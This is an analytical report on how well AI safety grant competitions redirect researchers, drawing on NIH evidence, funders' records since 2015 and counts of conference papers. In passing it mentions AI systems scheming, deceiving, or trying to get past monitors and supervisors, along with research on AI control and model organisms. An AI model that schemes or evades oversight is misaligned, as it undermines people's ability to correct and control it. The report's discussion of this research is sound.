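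It's a bit puzzling where the extra productivity comes from. Before applying, scientists in both groups had published about 17 papers each as first or last author, and reviewers gave the targeted applications somewhat worse scores. Yet afterwards the targeted applicants published 10.3 such papers on average and the others 9.0. Perhaps neglected topics have more easy discoveries left. That would be encouraging for a young field, but this explanation is a guess.

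Both the extra papers and the shift in subject faded after four to five years, according to Myers, who concludes that a lasting change might take much larger sums. His 2023 slides seem to contradict this, with the answer "yes" under the question "Are re-directions persistent?" The appendix covers only the five years after the decision, and total payments on an average award came to nearly five times the first year's, which suggests that most grants ran for about that long. Both statements could be true if scientists stay on the new subject while the money lasts and then gradually return to their old one. For a funder planning a budget, it is safer to assume that the effects fade.

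Myers was also surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists to change what their laboratory studies. A scientist who needs a year to learn a new field has to fund it from a grant meant to produce papers. The NIH evidence therefore gives some support to paying for a year of retraining, one of the remedies for relabelling, because the scientists who took it would probably have stayed in their fields otherwise.

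### Larger grants, longer grants and freer grants

A funder without enough money to get researchers to change direction might hope to encourage them by designing the grant differently. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this with a survey experiment. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 large American research institutions and got 4,175 usable answers, a response rate of a little over 3%. The professors who answered had similar records of grants and publications to those who didn't.

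Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked. The survey randomly set the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. Professors then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The last two columns of the table apply Myers and Tham's estimates to the whole range of each feature.

| Change the grant would allow | Share who picked it | Effect of $2m instead of $100,000 | Effect of 10 years instead of 2 |
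|---|---|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% | +8 points | +3 points |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% | +5 points | +2 points |
| Work faster | 36% | −7 points | −9 points |
| Go in new directions | 33% | −5 points | +1 point |
| Be more accurate or reliable | 17% | −1 point | +3 points |

Only the two effects on speed and the effect of money on ongoing projects are clearly different from zero after correcting for multiple comparisons. The estimate for new directions still gives some reason to doubt that bigger grants make scientists bolder, since a grant twenty times as large made professors slightly less likely to try something new. Myers and Tham suggest that a new direction needs scarce inputs, such as the right postdoctoral researcher, so a small grant is enough to explore it and additional money goes to existing work.

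Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on the average professor. Professors without tenure still face a tenure decision on a fixed date, however long their grants last. Professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 to have a grant last an extra year.

Respondents were answering about hypothetical money and did not have to act on their answers. A windfall also differs from a competitive grant, whose applicants have already promised to do something. But the small effects fit the NIH results, and Myers and Tham likewise conclude from them that a grant's terms matter mainly by changing who applies, and much less by changing what the winners do.

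Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) found larger differences by comparing two funders of leading biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gives larger, longer grants with fewer conditions than the NIH does, in effect backing a person more than a project. As Myers and Tham summarise the results, HHMI's scientists produced more papers with very high impact and more with very low impact, and were more likely to change direction. One would expect these results from people taking bigger risks.

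The two funders differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show whether the size, length or freedom of the grants caused the effect. HHMI may also be good at choosing scientists who were already about to do something new. A further problem for a safety funder is that HHMI's scientists changed direction toward whatever interested them. Freedom could help someone who already worries about loss of control and lacks the time to work on it, but it probably wouldn't lead a virologist to take up AI safety.

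Choosing the right people may matter more than any of this. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham modelled how American professors divide up research money and time, and estimated that a better division would raise output as much as increasing total budgets by roughly 40% under the current one. They also found that the gap between a researcher's actual and best level of funding was often hard to predict, which limits how much of that gain a real funder could achieve.

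### What happens to people who move a long way

Even if a grant persuades someone to switch fields, their work may be worse than what they would have done in their old field. A 2025 study in *Nature* found that the further a paper departs from its authors' earlier work, the less impact it tends to have, an effect the study called the "pivot penalty".

When COVID-19 emerged, demand for research on one subject rose almost overnight, and researchers moved into it from many fields. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* describes a comparison of 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but among them impact still fell the further researchers had moved from their previous work. Average citations would have overstated how well the newcomers were doing, because much of their advantage came from the subject.

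The pivot penalty isn't a causal estimate in the way that the NIH comparison is, because nobody assigned researchers to move, and those who moved may have differed from those who stayed. An outside review, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but listed other explanations that could have been explored further, including that citations to unfamiliar work may come later. Dashun Wang, a co-author of the paper, told Physics World that changing direction seems to put researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially", and recommended anchoring new work in the conventions of a field one already knows.

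Other evidence points the other way. *Become a better you* (2021) compared the impact of scientists' later work with that of their own earlier work. The further scientists had moved from their earlier research, the more likely they were to have improved, and the larger the improvement was. The paper acknowledges that some scientists might have been moving into fashionable fields, where every paper gets more citations, but the correlation was strong in every version of the analysis.

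These two findings conflict less than they seem to. A scientist has a "later" record only after moving, staying and continuing to publish, so the second comparison probably leaves out people whose move failed. A funder who pays scientists to move also pays for the moves that fail. The pivot penalty is therefore probably the better guide to what to expect from a first grant, and the more positive finding probably describes the people who are still in the new field ten years later.

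Recruiting people early doesn't avoid the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looked at applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise or reputation to lose. Those who applied in a new discipline were still less likely to get in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The admission penalty was roughly three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender who published in the target discipline. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, since these applicants may be better prepared in other ways. Still, introductions may help, and they cost a funder much less than $4 million.

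People can stay out of a field for reasons other than money. In the appendix to his 2020 paper, Myers cites research showing that after eminent scientists died unexpectedly, scientists from neighbouring fields moved in, apparently because there was less competition or there were fewer gatekeepers. AI safety is young enough that it may have few gatekeepers, although a small group of reviewers who all know each other could become gatekeepers.

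### Telling a real switch from a new label

Before awarding any money, the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tried to detect whether applicants were really changing direction. In 2011 it turned 24 "provocative questions" about cancer into two targeted calls, hoping to attract new thinking. NCI's *2012 PQ pre review evaluation report* (2012) describes how its evaluators then used an automated comparison of texts to score each application on its relevance to the question and its "focus shift", or how far it departed from the applicant's previous work.

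An application with high relevance and a low shift comes from a specialist, who may or may not need the grant. High scores on both should indicate someone moving into the field. But the text comparison measures only vocabulary, so an applicant who skilfully relabels their work can raise both scores and look like an ideal recruit. Comparing the papers that winners and losers publish afterwards, as Myers did, is slower but much more convincing. The funder needs to keep the names of good applicants it rejected and follow them for several years, which costs almost nothing if it decides to do so at the start.

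### Where the results end up

Even research that stays on its subject may be useful for something else. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) used the same accident in NIH budgets to study how extra medical research affects drug companies. They looked at windfalls to whole research areas, such as the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, rather than to individual winners. According to Myers's summary, an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more industry patents and led companies to spend more on their own research. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

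Grants to companies show the same scatter. Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied the US Department of Energy's grants of $150,000 to $1 million to firms with fewer than 500 employees, each for an invention the department had described in a call. Some states add 25% to 100% to these awards, and the number doing so grew from 6 to 16 between 2006 and 2017. A technology therefore gets extra money if the firms working on it happen to be in one of these states, which has little to do with how promising the technology is. Howell (2017) had already found that such grants help the firms that win them.

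For each additional $1 million, inventors worldwide produced about 2.9 more patents. Only 0.75 of these came from the winning firms, about 1 came from other American firms and inventors, and 1.19 came from foreign ones. Just 37% of the extra patents were in the technologies closest to what the department had asked for.

Myers reports that tracing the effects through citations would have missed about half of the spillovers. A safety funder that counts only papers that acknowledge its funding or cite its winners could easily miss much of what its grants did. Much of the effect on patents was also in areas the funder wasn't targeting. That is a bonus for the Department of Energy, but a safety funder may not see it that way if a method for controlling models mostly helps companies build more capable ones.

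The results for firms may also apply poorly to safety research. These companies wanted something to sell, whereas much safety work brings in little revenue because it is a public good.

### How much of this applies to AI

Changing research direction is probably cheaper in machine learning than in medicine. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and that specialised knowledge also ties people to their subject. Someone who trains image classifiers can start looking for hidden triggers in language models with much the same computers, software and skills. As an illustration, a 30% change at a tenth of the NIH estimate would cost about $400,000, which is within the range of many awards in AI safety competitions. No study has measured the actual cost in machine learning. The NIH figures are likely a better guide for a cryptographer or an economist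 moving into AI safety, who has to learn a new body of knowledge.

If researchers can move into AI safety in three months, they can leave as quickly, so the effect of a grant might not last the four to five years seen in medicine. Easy entry also means that more of the money goes to people who would have come anyway, especially now that the subject is prominent.

A machine learning team can often finish a project in months, whereas medical researchers may need years to go from an award to a paper, so comparing grant winners and losers could give an early answer within a year or two. Fast publication could also make the pivot penalty worse, because newcomers do their weakest work at the start, and their early results may be out of date by the time they have learned the field.

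Computing power could be a scarce input in AI safety research, as laboratory equipment is in medicine. An academic who wants to study the behaviour of large models may need more computing than a normal grant can buy, or access that only a frontier developer can give. Experienced safety researchers are also scarce. If Myers and Tham are right that scarce inputs push large grants toward existing projects, then larger awards alone will mostly expand the groups that already work on safety. The UK's offer of cloud computing and expert time alongside cash makes sense because newcomers can't easily buy either.

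Company salaries are the largest difference from the NIH setting. A biomedical professor who loses one NIH competition can usually enter another, but a machine learning researcher and the doctoral students in the group can also leave for companies that pay several times as much. A grant to a professor does little to match those offers, so it may keep the professor on the subject while the people who do most of the work leave.

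Departures from academia would also make a grant's effects harder to measure. A student who uses a safety grant to learn how to test models for deception and then joins a frontier developer's safety team will stop appearing in the academic record. In data like Myers's, the grant's effect would appear to fade, though for the funder this may be the best possible outcome. The data would look the same if the student went to work in advertising, so a follow-up has to track where people went as well as what they published.

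Targeted calls draw mostly on researchers who already work close to the subject, and offering more money does little to attract others. This result probably does carry over to AI safety, because it depends on people more than on equipment. How much an AI safety competition can achieve therefore depends on how many capable people are within reach when it opens. Training programmes, introductions and small exploratory grants in the years before a call may improve its applications more than doubling the money on offer.

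## What funders' records show about AI safety competitions since 2015

Myers could compare winners with equally good applicants who lost because the NIH keeps records of both. AI safety funders usually publish only a list of winners, with a sentence or two on each project. The lists show roughly how many people want the money, how hard it is to win and what kinds of researchers get it. For one early round, a co-funder also tried to judge which grants had been worth making.

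### The Future of Life Institute's round of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research. The Institute put $6 million of this into a competition. Tegmark (2015), the Institute's president, reported in *AI grant results* that it received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, and that reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals.

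The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) names the 37 winners of the institute's 2015 grant competition, about one in eight applicants and about half of those invited. A new Oxford centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million. Four grants paid for conferences and training, and the other 32 paid for research projects, with a median of about $130,000. The report puts the total at $7.1 million, the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million, and the listed grants add up to $6.7 million.

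Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it expected good proposals to go unfunded otherwise. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the projects a year and a half after they began and sorts most of them into groups:

- Four seemed especially likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably wouldn't have happened without the competition.
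- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.
- Six were on policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have chosen them, and thought some would have gone ahead regardless.
- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and to its summer programme. Open Philanthropy later funded both directly.

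If the groups don't overlap, they cover 29 projects, and the other eight have no verdict.

Open Philanthropy was reviewing a competition it had paid for. Daniel Dewey, the staff member who chose the best four projects, had helped the Institute run the round, and the Institute's staff read the review before publication. These ties should have made the review more favorable, yet only 13 of the 37 projects, about a third, got a clearly good verdict. In the invented round, four winners in ten did new and relevant work, an assumption that now looks about right or slightly generous. But Dewey had low confidence in the sorting because Open Philanthropy hadn't evaluated the projects in depth, and someone who thought more highly of policy research would have sorted them differently.

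The Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers published by the winners and 87 workshops that they had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy gave these numbers as a rough indication of how many researchers had encountered the ideas. It thought its funding had added little to the numbers, since the competition would have happened anyway.

The low budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. On its reviewers' advice, the Institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. In its account of the original grant, Open Philanthropy suspected that this had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and that it might help explain why few winners worked on deep learning. Only one of the 32 project titles mentions deep networks, the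 technique behind every frontier model. Going by the NIH evidence on switching costs, $60,000 a year is also far too little to turn a laboratory towards a new subject, so it would mostly have attracted people who were already interested.

One reviewer, Dario Amodei, had a visible effect on who won. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and ten went through. Open Philanthropy believes those ten would have been rejected without his support. Four of them won grants, so about one winner in nine probably owed its place to him. Their 40% success rate wasn't far below the average for finalists, which suggests that the first round rejected proposals about as good as some of those it kept. But ten is a small sample, and Amodei could argue for them again in the second round.

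Open Philanthropy became somewhat more worried about relabelling. It named no projects and gave no count, so this is an insider's suspicion that can't be turned into a rate. Some of the eight projects without a verdict may be examples, but outsiders can't tell.

About eight projects were below the line for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so they are the projects most likely to have happened only because of its money. The review does not match this group to the other eight projects. Going by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Without Open Philanthropy's contribution, the panel might have funded some of them anyway by cutting the other projects' budgets.

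### Who stayed, and what the Institute did next

Several of the 2015 winners stayed in the field. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who received the largest project grant ($342,727), opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI the following year. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the center $5.5 million and that the Future of Life Institute also funded it. Owain Evans won $227,212 to study how AI could learn human values from imperfect human choices. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Evans worked, Evans was running an AI safety internship programme there in 2016 and led two papers that year. Paul Christiano, who won $50,000, later led alignment research at OpenAI.

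This is encouraging, but these people were already committed to the subject and are also the easiest to trace. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, says that $49,310 from the competition and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. The money was useful in keeping an existing project going for a year, but it didn't draw anyone in from another field.

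Whether the mainstream computer scientists were still working on safety five years later would be a much better test of the competition than the careers of people who had entered the field before it. One of these computer scientists, Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association for AI research, said the grant would start work on "unknown unknowns", situations that an AI system's designers hadn't foreseen. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him on how this departs from earlier AI research.

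The Future of Life Institute ran a second round in 2018, limited to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) shows that 181 applicants requested $47 million and that $2 million was awarded. Applicants had requested more than twice as much in 2015, when the subject was broader. The narrower subject may have kept out some projects relabelled as safety research, but also some researchers who would have switched to it.

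### The National Science Foundation's programme, 2023–2024

The 2015 round may have had a small effect on government funding. An official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Russell, partly because of an open letter the Institute had organised, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the agency's calls. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the competition itself had contributed.

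In 2023 the NSF opened *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a competition devoted to AI safety, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which had helped create Open Philanthropy. The planned budget was $20 million over two years, for about nine projects a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Only American universities and nonprofits could apply, and all applicants had to write a project description of up to 15 pages, with no shorter preliminary application.

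The NSF's call has unusually explicit rules that make it harder, though not impossible, to relabel old work as safety research. The NSF refused to consider projects that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing safety, or that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. Each proposal needed a separate section explaining how the team would check its safety claims, and larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. The NSF returned proposals that lacked these elements without reviewing them.

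In June 2024 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. All the winning teams came from universities or a university's research institute. A University of Virginia team planned to build rare but realistic traffic scenarios to find failures in self-driving software. Princeton researchers planned to develop a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and steps in when necessary. About half of the projects concern robots, vehicles or power systems, and only Harvard's summary mentions generative AI by name.

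Much of this is solid safety engineering, and some of it could transfer to AI agents, since a monitor that interrupts an agent is somewhat like a supervisor that interrupts a robot. However, a robot that hits an obstacle isn't trying to get past its supervisor, and loss of control is much harder to prevent when a system is trying to do that. The NSF also excluded research on protecting AI from deliberate attackers, but two years later Open Philanthropy marked the search for inputs that make language models misbehave as one of its favourite topics.

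The announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so the success rate is unknown. It probably covers only the first of the programme's two deadlines, because $10.9 million is close to one year's budget and two of the 11 awards were made before the second deadline. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported those two awards, both to the University of Pennsylvania, in December 2023.

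The NSF's test of success was that developers of future systems should be able to explain why a system is safe to deploy and support this with rigorous evidence. Few funders set themselves such a clear test, and it is an ambitious one for a programme of this size. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 with More to Come* puts the agency's total spending on AI that year at more than $800 million, so the safety programme was a little over 1% of it.

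### Competitions paid for by AI companies

In 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million competition for research on keeping AI systems aligned once they are far more capable than people. OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded it. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI said it particularly wanted applicants who had never worked on alignment, and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

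*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, gives an acceptance rate below 2% for OpenAI's grant competition. OpenAI's announcement came too early to include a count of applicants or winners. If the average award was $200,000, the fund paid for 50 projects, and a rate below 2% means that more than 2,500 people or teams applied. Many probably spent little time on their applications, since OpenAI told them to keep the main form short. Under the contest model, serious contenders probably spent much more.

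In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that had set up the grants, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The funding seems to have continued, as Oxford announced its award that November. The award pays for the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, whose ideas formed the core of the proposal. He examines the internal parts of language models to try to work out how they reason. His supervisor, Philip Torr, holds a chair in computer vision and machine learning, so the grant let a laboratory with wider interests support a student who wanted to work on safety. Supporting a student is an inexpensive way to enter the field and probably a good use of the money.

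The team's other offers were more vulnerable because they depended on people who then left. OpenAI had told winners that they could join an online group with its alignment researchers, and that it planned office hours where they could discuss their work. Such access is scarce, and outside researchers can't buy it. OpenAI required only a short email each quarter and public results at the end. This kept paperwork light but gave it little to base an evaluation on.

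OpenAI later supported alignment competitions partly through other organizations, including £5.6 million for the UK's Alignment Project. In its own open call in 2026, OpenAI sought studies of AI's economic and social effects. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the Tax Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute among the winners.

The AI Safety Fund is less dependent on any one company, because four companies and several philanthropies contributed to it. Its calls in late 2024 covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, and tests of AI agents and synthetic content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now manages the fund, reviewers chose 11 of more than 100 proposals, or about 10%.

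Only four of these winners are universities. The others include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents can carry out steps towards large-scale harm. Most of the projects concern dangerous misuse, and as a group they're much more directly related to catastrophic risk than the NSF's. But some of these organisations existed to do this kind of work, so they might have found the money elsewhere, and the grant most likely let them do more of it or do it sooner.

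The Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend what remains of the original total of more than $10 million on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

### The largest open calls, 2025–2026

Open Philanthropy described its $40 million 2025 call for proposals as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for safety funding. It therefore made applying easy. It offered $50,000 to $5 million for anything from computing costs to a new research institute. It would also pay to set up a new professor's laboratory, even for applicants who might still choose a job in industry. Its earlier alignment grants had gone largely to established academics, and the recipients it named include professors at Stanford, Columbia and MIT.

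The call closed in April, but the form stayed open until July for applicants whom Open Philanthropy had asked to revise their ideas. This underrated feature can help someone from another field who has a good idea but describes it badly. Most competitions reject such applicants without explanation.

Open Philanthropy didn't give the number of applicants, or the share who were new to safety, in the call or in its chief executive's later letter. Its spending is the best available clue to the experiment's results. It had said it would go well beyond $40 million if the applications were good enough, and its technical safety grants more than tripled that year. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers published by the research training programme MATS, mentions future calls as part of the job. The increase in grants and the mention of future calls suggest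 that the funder liked the applications it received, but they don't show how many of the winners would have found other money.

The UK's Alignment Project published more about its applicants (see the figures in the opening section). The UK AI Security Institute describes three of the 60 winning projects at some length, and these examples illustrate how little readers can learn from a project summary about what would have happened without the grant.

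LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that judges how reliable its sources are and explains its reasoning in plain language. This is LawZero's central project and would very likely have continued without the grant. The economists Bergemann and Morris, who will study AI through the theory of incentives, look more like the newcomers that an open call should attract, because they bring established methods to a subject where few people use them.

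The third project is harder to classify. The Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a new way of training AI models, which Silverstein had already developed with a colleague. Its outcomes should be easier to predict than those of current methods, which could help developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether the method trains models faster and improves their performance. The project may be a fundamental contribution to alignment, or it may be work that would have gone ahead for other reasons. To judge this, a reviewer would need to know what the two had planned to do next, and even they might not be sure.

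Most of the 60 projects started in 2026, so it's too early to judge their outcomes. When the Institute announced the winners, it planned to open a second round that summer. It could learn a lot by asking returning applicants what they had done since the first round.

### What the numbers say about demand

The published figures are uneven, and the table leaves a gap where the funder's announcements give no number.

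| Competition | Applicants | Awards | Success rate | Who won | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | about 300 | 37 | 12% | Mostly universities, some nonprofits | 43 papers, 87 workshops, a co-funder's review |
| Future of Life Institute, 2018 | 181 | $2m of $47m requested | 4% of the money | — | — |
| NSF, first deadline | — | 11 | — | Universities | Summaries of plans |
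| OpenAI, from 2023 | — | — | below 2% | Includes Oxford | — |
| AI Safety Fund, calls of late 2024 | over 100 | 11 | about 10% | 4 universities, 7 others | Project titles |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | — | — | — | — | Total spending on technical safety |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | 7.5% | Universities and nonprofits, many fields | Summaries of plans |

A low success rate doesn't prove that the field needs more money, though funders often present it as proof. In the 2015 round, applicants asked for $105 million and the competition turned away seven in eight of them, yet Open Philanthropy concluded that its $1.2 million, on top of Musk's $6 million, was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. It also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the Institute's poll of reviewers had led it to expect.

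That was a decade ago, and the supply of good proposals has almost certainly grown. The jump in Open Philanthropy's spending in 2025 is decent evidence of this, because the funder could have kept the money. The number of applicants is weaker evidence, because the same team can enter several competitions and a 300-word form attracts people who would not write a 15-page proposal.

The records are more useful for showing who enters, because a competition's rules strongly influence who applies before any reviewer reads a proposal. The NSF required applicants to be from American institutions and to write long proposals, and it got teams of engineering professors. The AI Safety Fund asked for specific tests of dangerous capabilities, and most of its money went to organisations outside universities. In 2015, the pressure to keep budgets small may have driven away the researchers whose subject turned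 out to matter most. A funder that wants different winners should probably change the terms of its call before changing its reviewers.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

About 260 applicants to the 2015 competition were rejected. The competition would look like a success if, say, half of the comparable winners went on to do safety research and only a tenth of the rejected applicants did, but most of the money would look wasted if the two shares were similar. Nobody has published either share. Open Philanthropy said it couldn't share the rejected proposals, which is fair to the applicants, but a funder can track what applicants publish without revealing who they are.

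Open Philanthropy's late contribution created a small version of the accident that Myers used. It moved the funding line down by about eight projects, for reasons that had little to do with those projects in particular. Someone could compare them with the proposals just below the new line. Someone could also compare the ten finalists Amodei championed, of which four won and at least four lost. Groups this small can't prove anything, but they would be a better guide than the winners' own progress reports.

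The Alignment Project is a more promising source of evidence. It rejected 41 shortlisted teams, all of which had an expert's help with their full proposals. Reviewers are poor at ranking good proposals, so many of the 41 were probably about as good as many of the winners. If half of the rejected teams are working on alignment two years later, more than three quarters of the 60 winners would have to be doing so for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. One round can therefore reliably reveal only a large effect.

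Pooling rounds would help, and it is practical because the sponsors overlap. Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all funded both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. They would need to agree on how to tell whether someone still works on safety, whether at a company or a university.

Surveying rejected applicants a year after each decision would also help. The funder could ask whether they had done the project anyway, in full or in part. Applicants who hope to apply again might overstate how much they did to show commitment, or understate it to show that the grant mattered. The funder could check their answers against their publications.

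### AI Forge: questions set with the developers

In most of these rounds, the funder wrote the questions with some outside advice. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew well. AI Forge, a new programme of the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, gives AI companies a formal role in choosing the research. According to DARPA, a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will identify, fund and manage university-led projects. A nonprofit will run the forum. The agencies are also working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers on testing.

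The programme covers interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), AI control (methods meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The NSF had ruled out adversarial robustness in 2023. All three subjects bear on catastrophic risk, although DARPA's stated aim is to make AI dependable enough for national security work.

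Companies know which safety problems they can't solve, and they have seen failures in their own models that outsiders haven't. A professor working on a problem that a frontier developer helped define is less likely to spend three years on something the developer fixed long ago, and the developer is more likely to read the result.

But DARPA also tells companies that joining AI Forge will strengthen their standing in national security, let them help shape how the government verifies AI systems, and let them benefit from working with top university researchers. Its projects are meant to be "pre-competitive", which means rival companies can share the results without losing an advantage. This fits the public-good argument well, but it fits less well with research a developer might find unwelcome, such as a way for outsiders to show that its newest model is too dangerous to release. The universities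 and agencies in the forum would have to press for that kind of work.

DARPA cites nearly 130 responses to its request for information as proof of urgent demand across the country. The responses show interest in the programme, but not how many teams have a good project to propose. AI Forge has a practical advantage over the earlier competitions because the people who choose its projects will also manage them. They can notice when a team has drifted back to its old research while there is still time and money to act.

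## What counts of published papers show about the direction of safety research

Funders' records mostly list only the winners. Counts of published papers also include work by people who lost or never applied, so they can show whether the whole field has moved towards safety. Papers usually name their funders in the acknowledgements, which gives a rough idea of how much of the movement comes from grants.

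### Sorting 55,794 papers

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at peer-reviewed conferences. A project completed in 2026 with a small grant from BlueDot Impact covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three of the most important conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, meaning work on misalignment and on the risks of highly capable models; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

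| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences' more than fourfold growth explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share of all papers, there would have been about 40 in 2026 instead of 999. Their share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled.

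Silva's separate count in *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences and shows almost the same curve. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the same jump after 2023. This is only partly independent confirmation, because both counts include the same three conferences and rely on DeepSeek models with similar definitions. But Silva also ran a second model from another company on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough for the paper to count. A good part of that 85% would have happened by chance. Borderline papers could therefore change the total for any one year, but probably not the overall trend.

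Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes a much broader count, using keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and explanation as well as safety. These made up about 8% of papers at the general AI conferences in 2025, a share that has been flat since 2019. One explanation for the difference from narrower counts is that researchers in neighbouring subjects moved into safety, or relabelled similar work as safety across the whole field.

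Silva's figures count against part of this explanation, because ethics papers stayed at 5–7% of the total while safety grew, so safety didn't grow at the expense of ethics. Stanford's keywords also seem to miss many papers, since Silva's safety and ethics classes together made up 10.6% of papers at the mainstream conferences in 2025, more than Stanford's share for a wider set of subjects. Some relabelling is still likely, especially of older work on explaining models, but no count measures how much.

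### The subjects that dominate

Four subjects account for 73% of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference classification. Interpretability has the most, with 657. Alignment training, or training a model to behave as its developers intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject until 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

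The subjects closest to loss of control hardly appear:

- tests for dangerous capabilities: 55 papers
- monitoring: 53
- scheming and deception: 34
- AI control: 9
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault: 5
- biological risk: 3

Together these come to 159 papers, or 7%. Silva found even fewer, with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk accounting for 28 of 2,182 safety papers. Silva's main criticism of the field is that it ignores racial harm (none of the safety papers names Black communities), but in both counts the risks used to justify safety research are a small part of what its researchers publish at conferences.

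These counts are an imperfect guide to the direction of research. Each paper is assigned only one main subject, so an interpretability paper that aims to catch a deceptive model counts as interpretability. The counts also exclude workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of the work on newer subjects appears. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of grants and events in the field up to June 2026, reports that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, the organisation most associated with AI control, about $25 million between 2021 and 2023. That money may have paid for people who publish outside these conferences, so a count of nine conference papers does not show that it mostly failed.

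Counts also can't measure whether a paper is useful. The three-conference classification doesn't score papers' relevance to existential risk, because language models judge this badly and human judgements can contradict each other. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers and concludes that most are not substantive, because academics write novel papers to get cited and hired. The author had been in the field for about a month, so this is an outsider's impression. But the incentive is real, and it fits the growth in subjects that make for interesting, publishable projects.

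### Whom the authors thank

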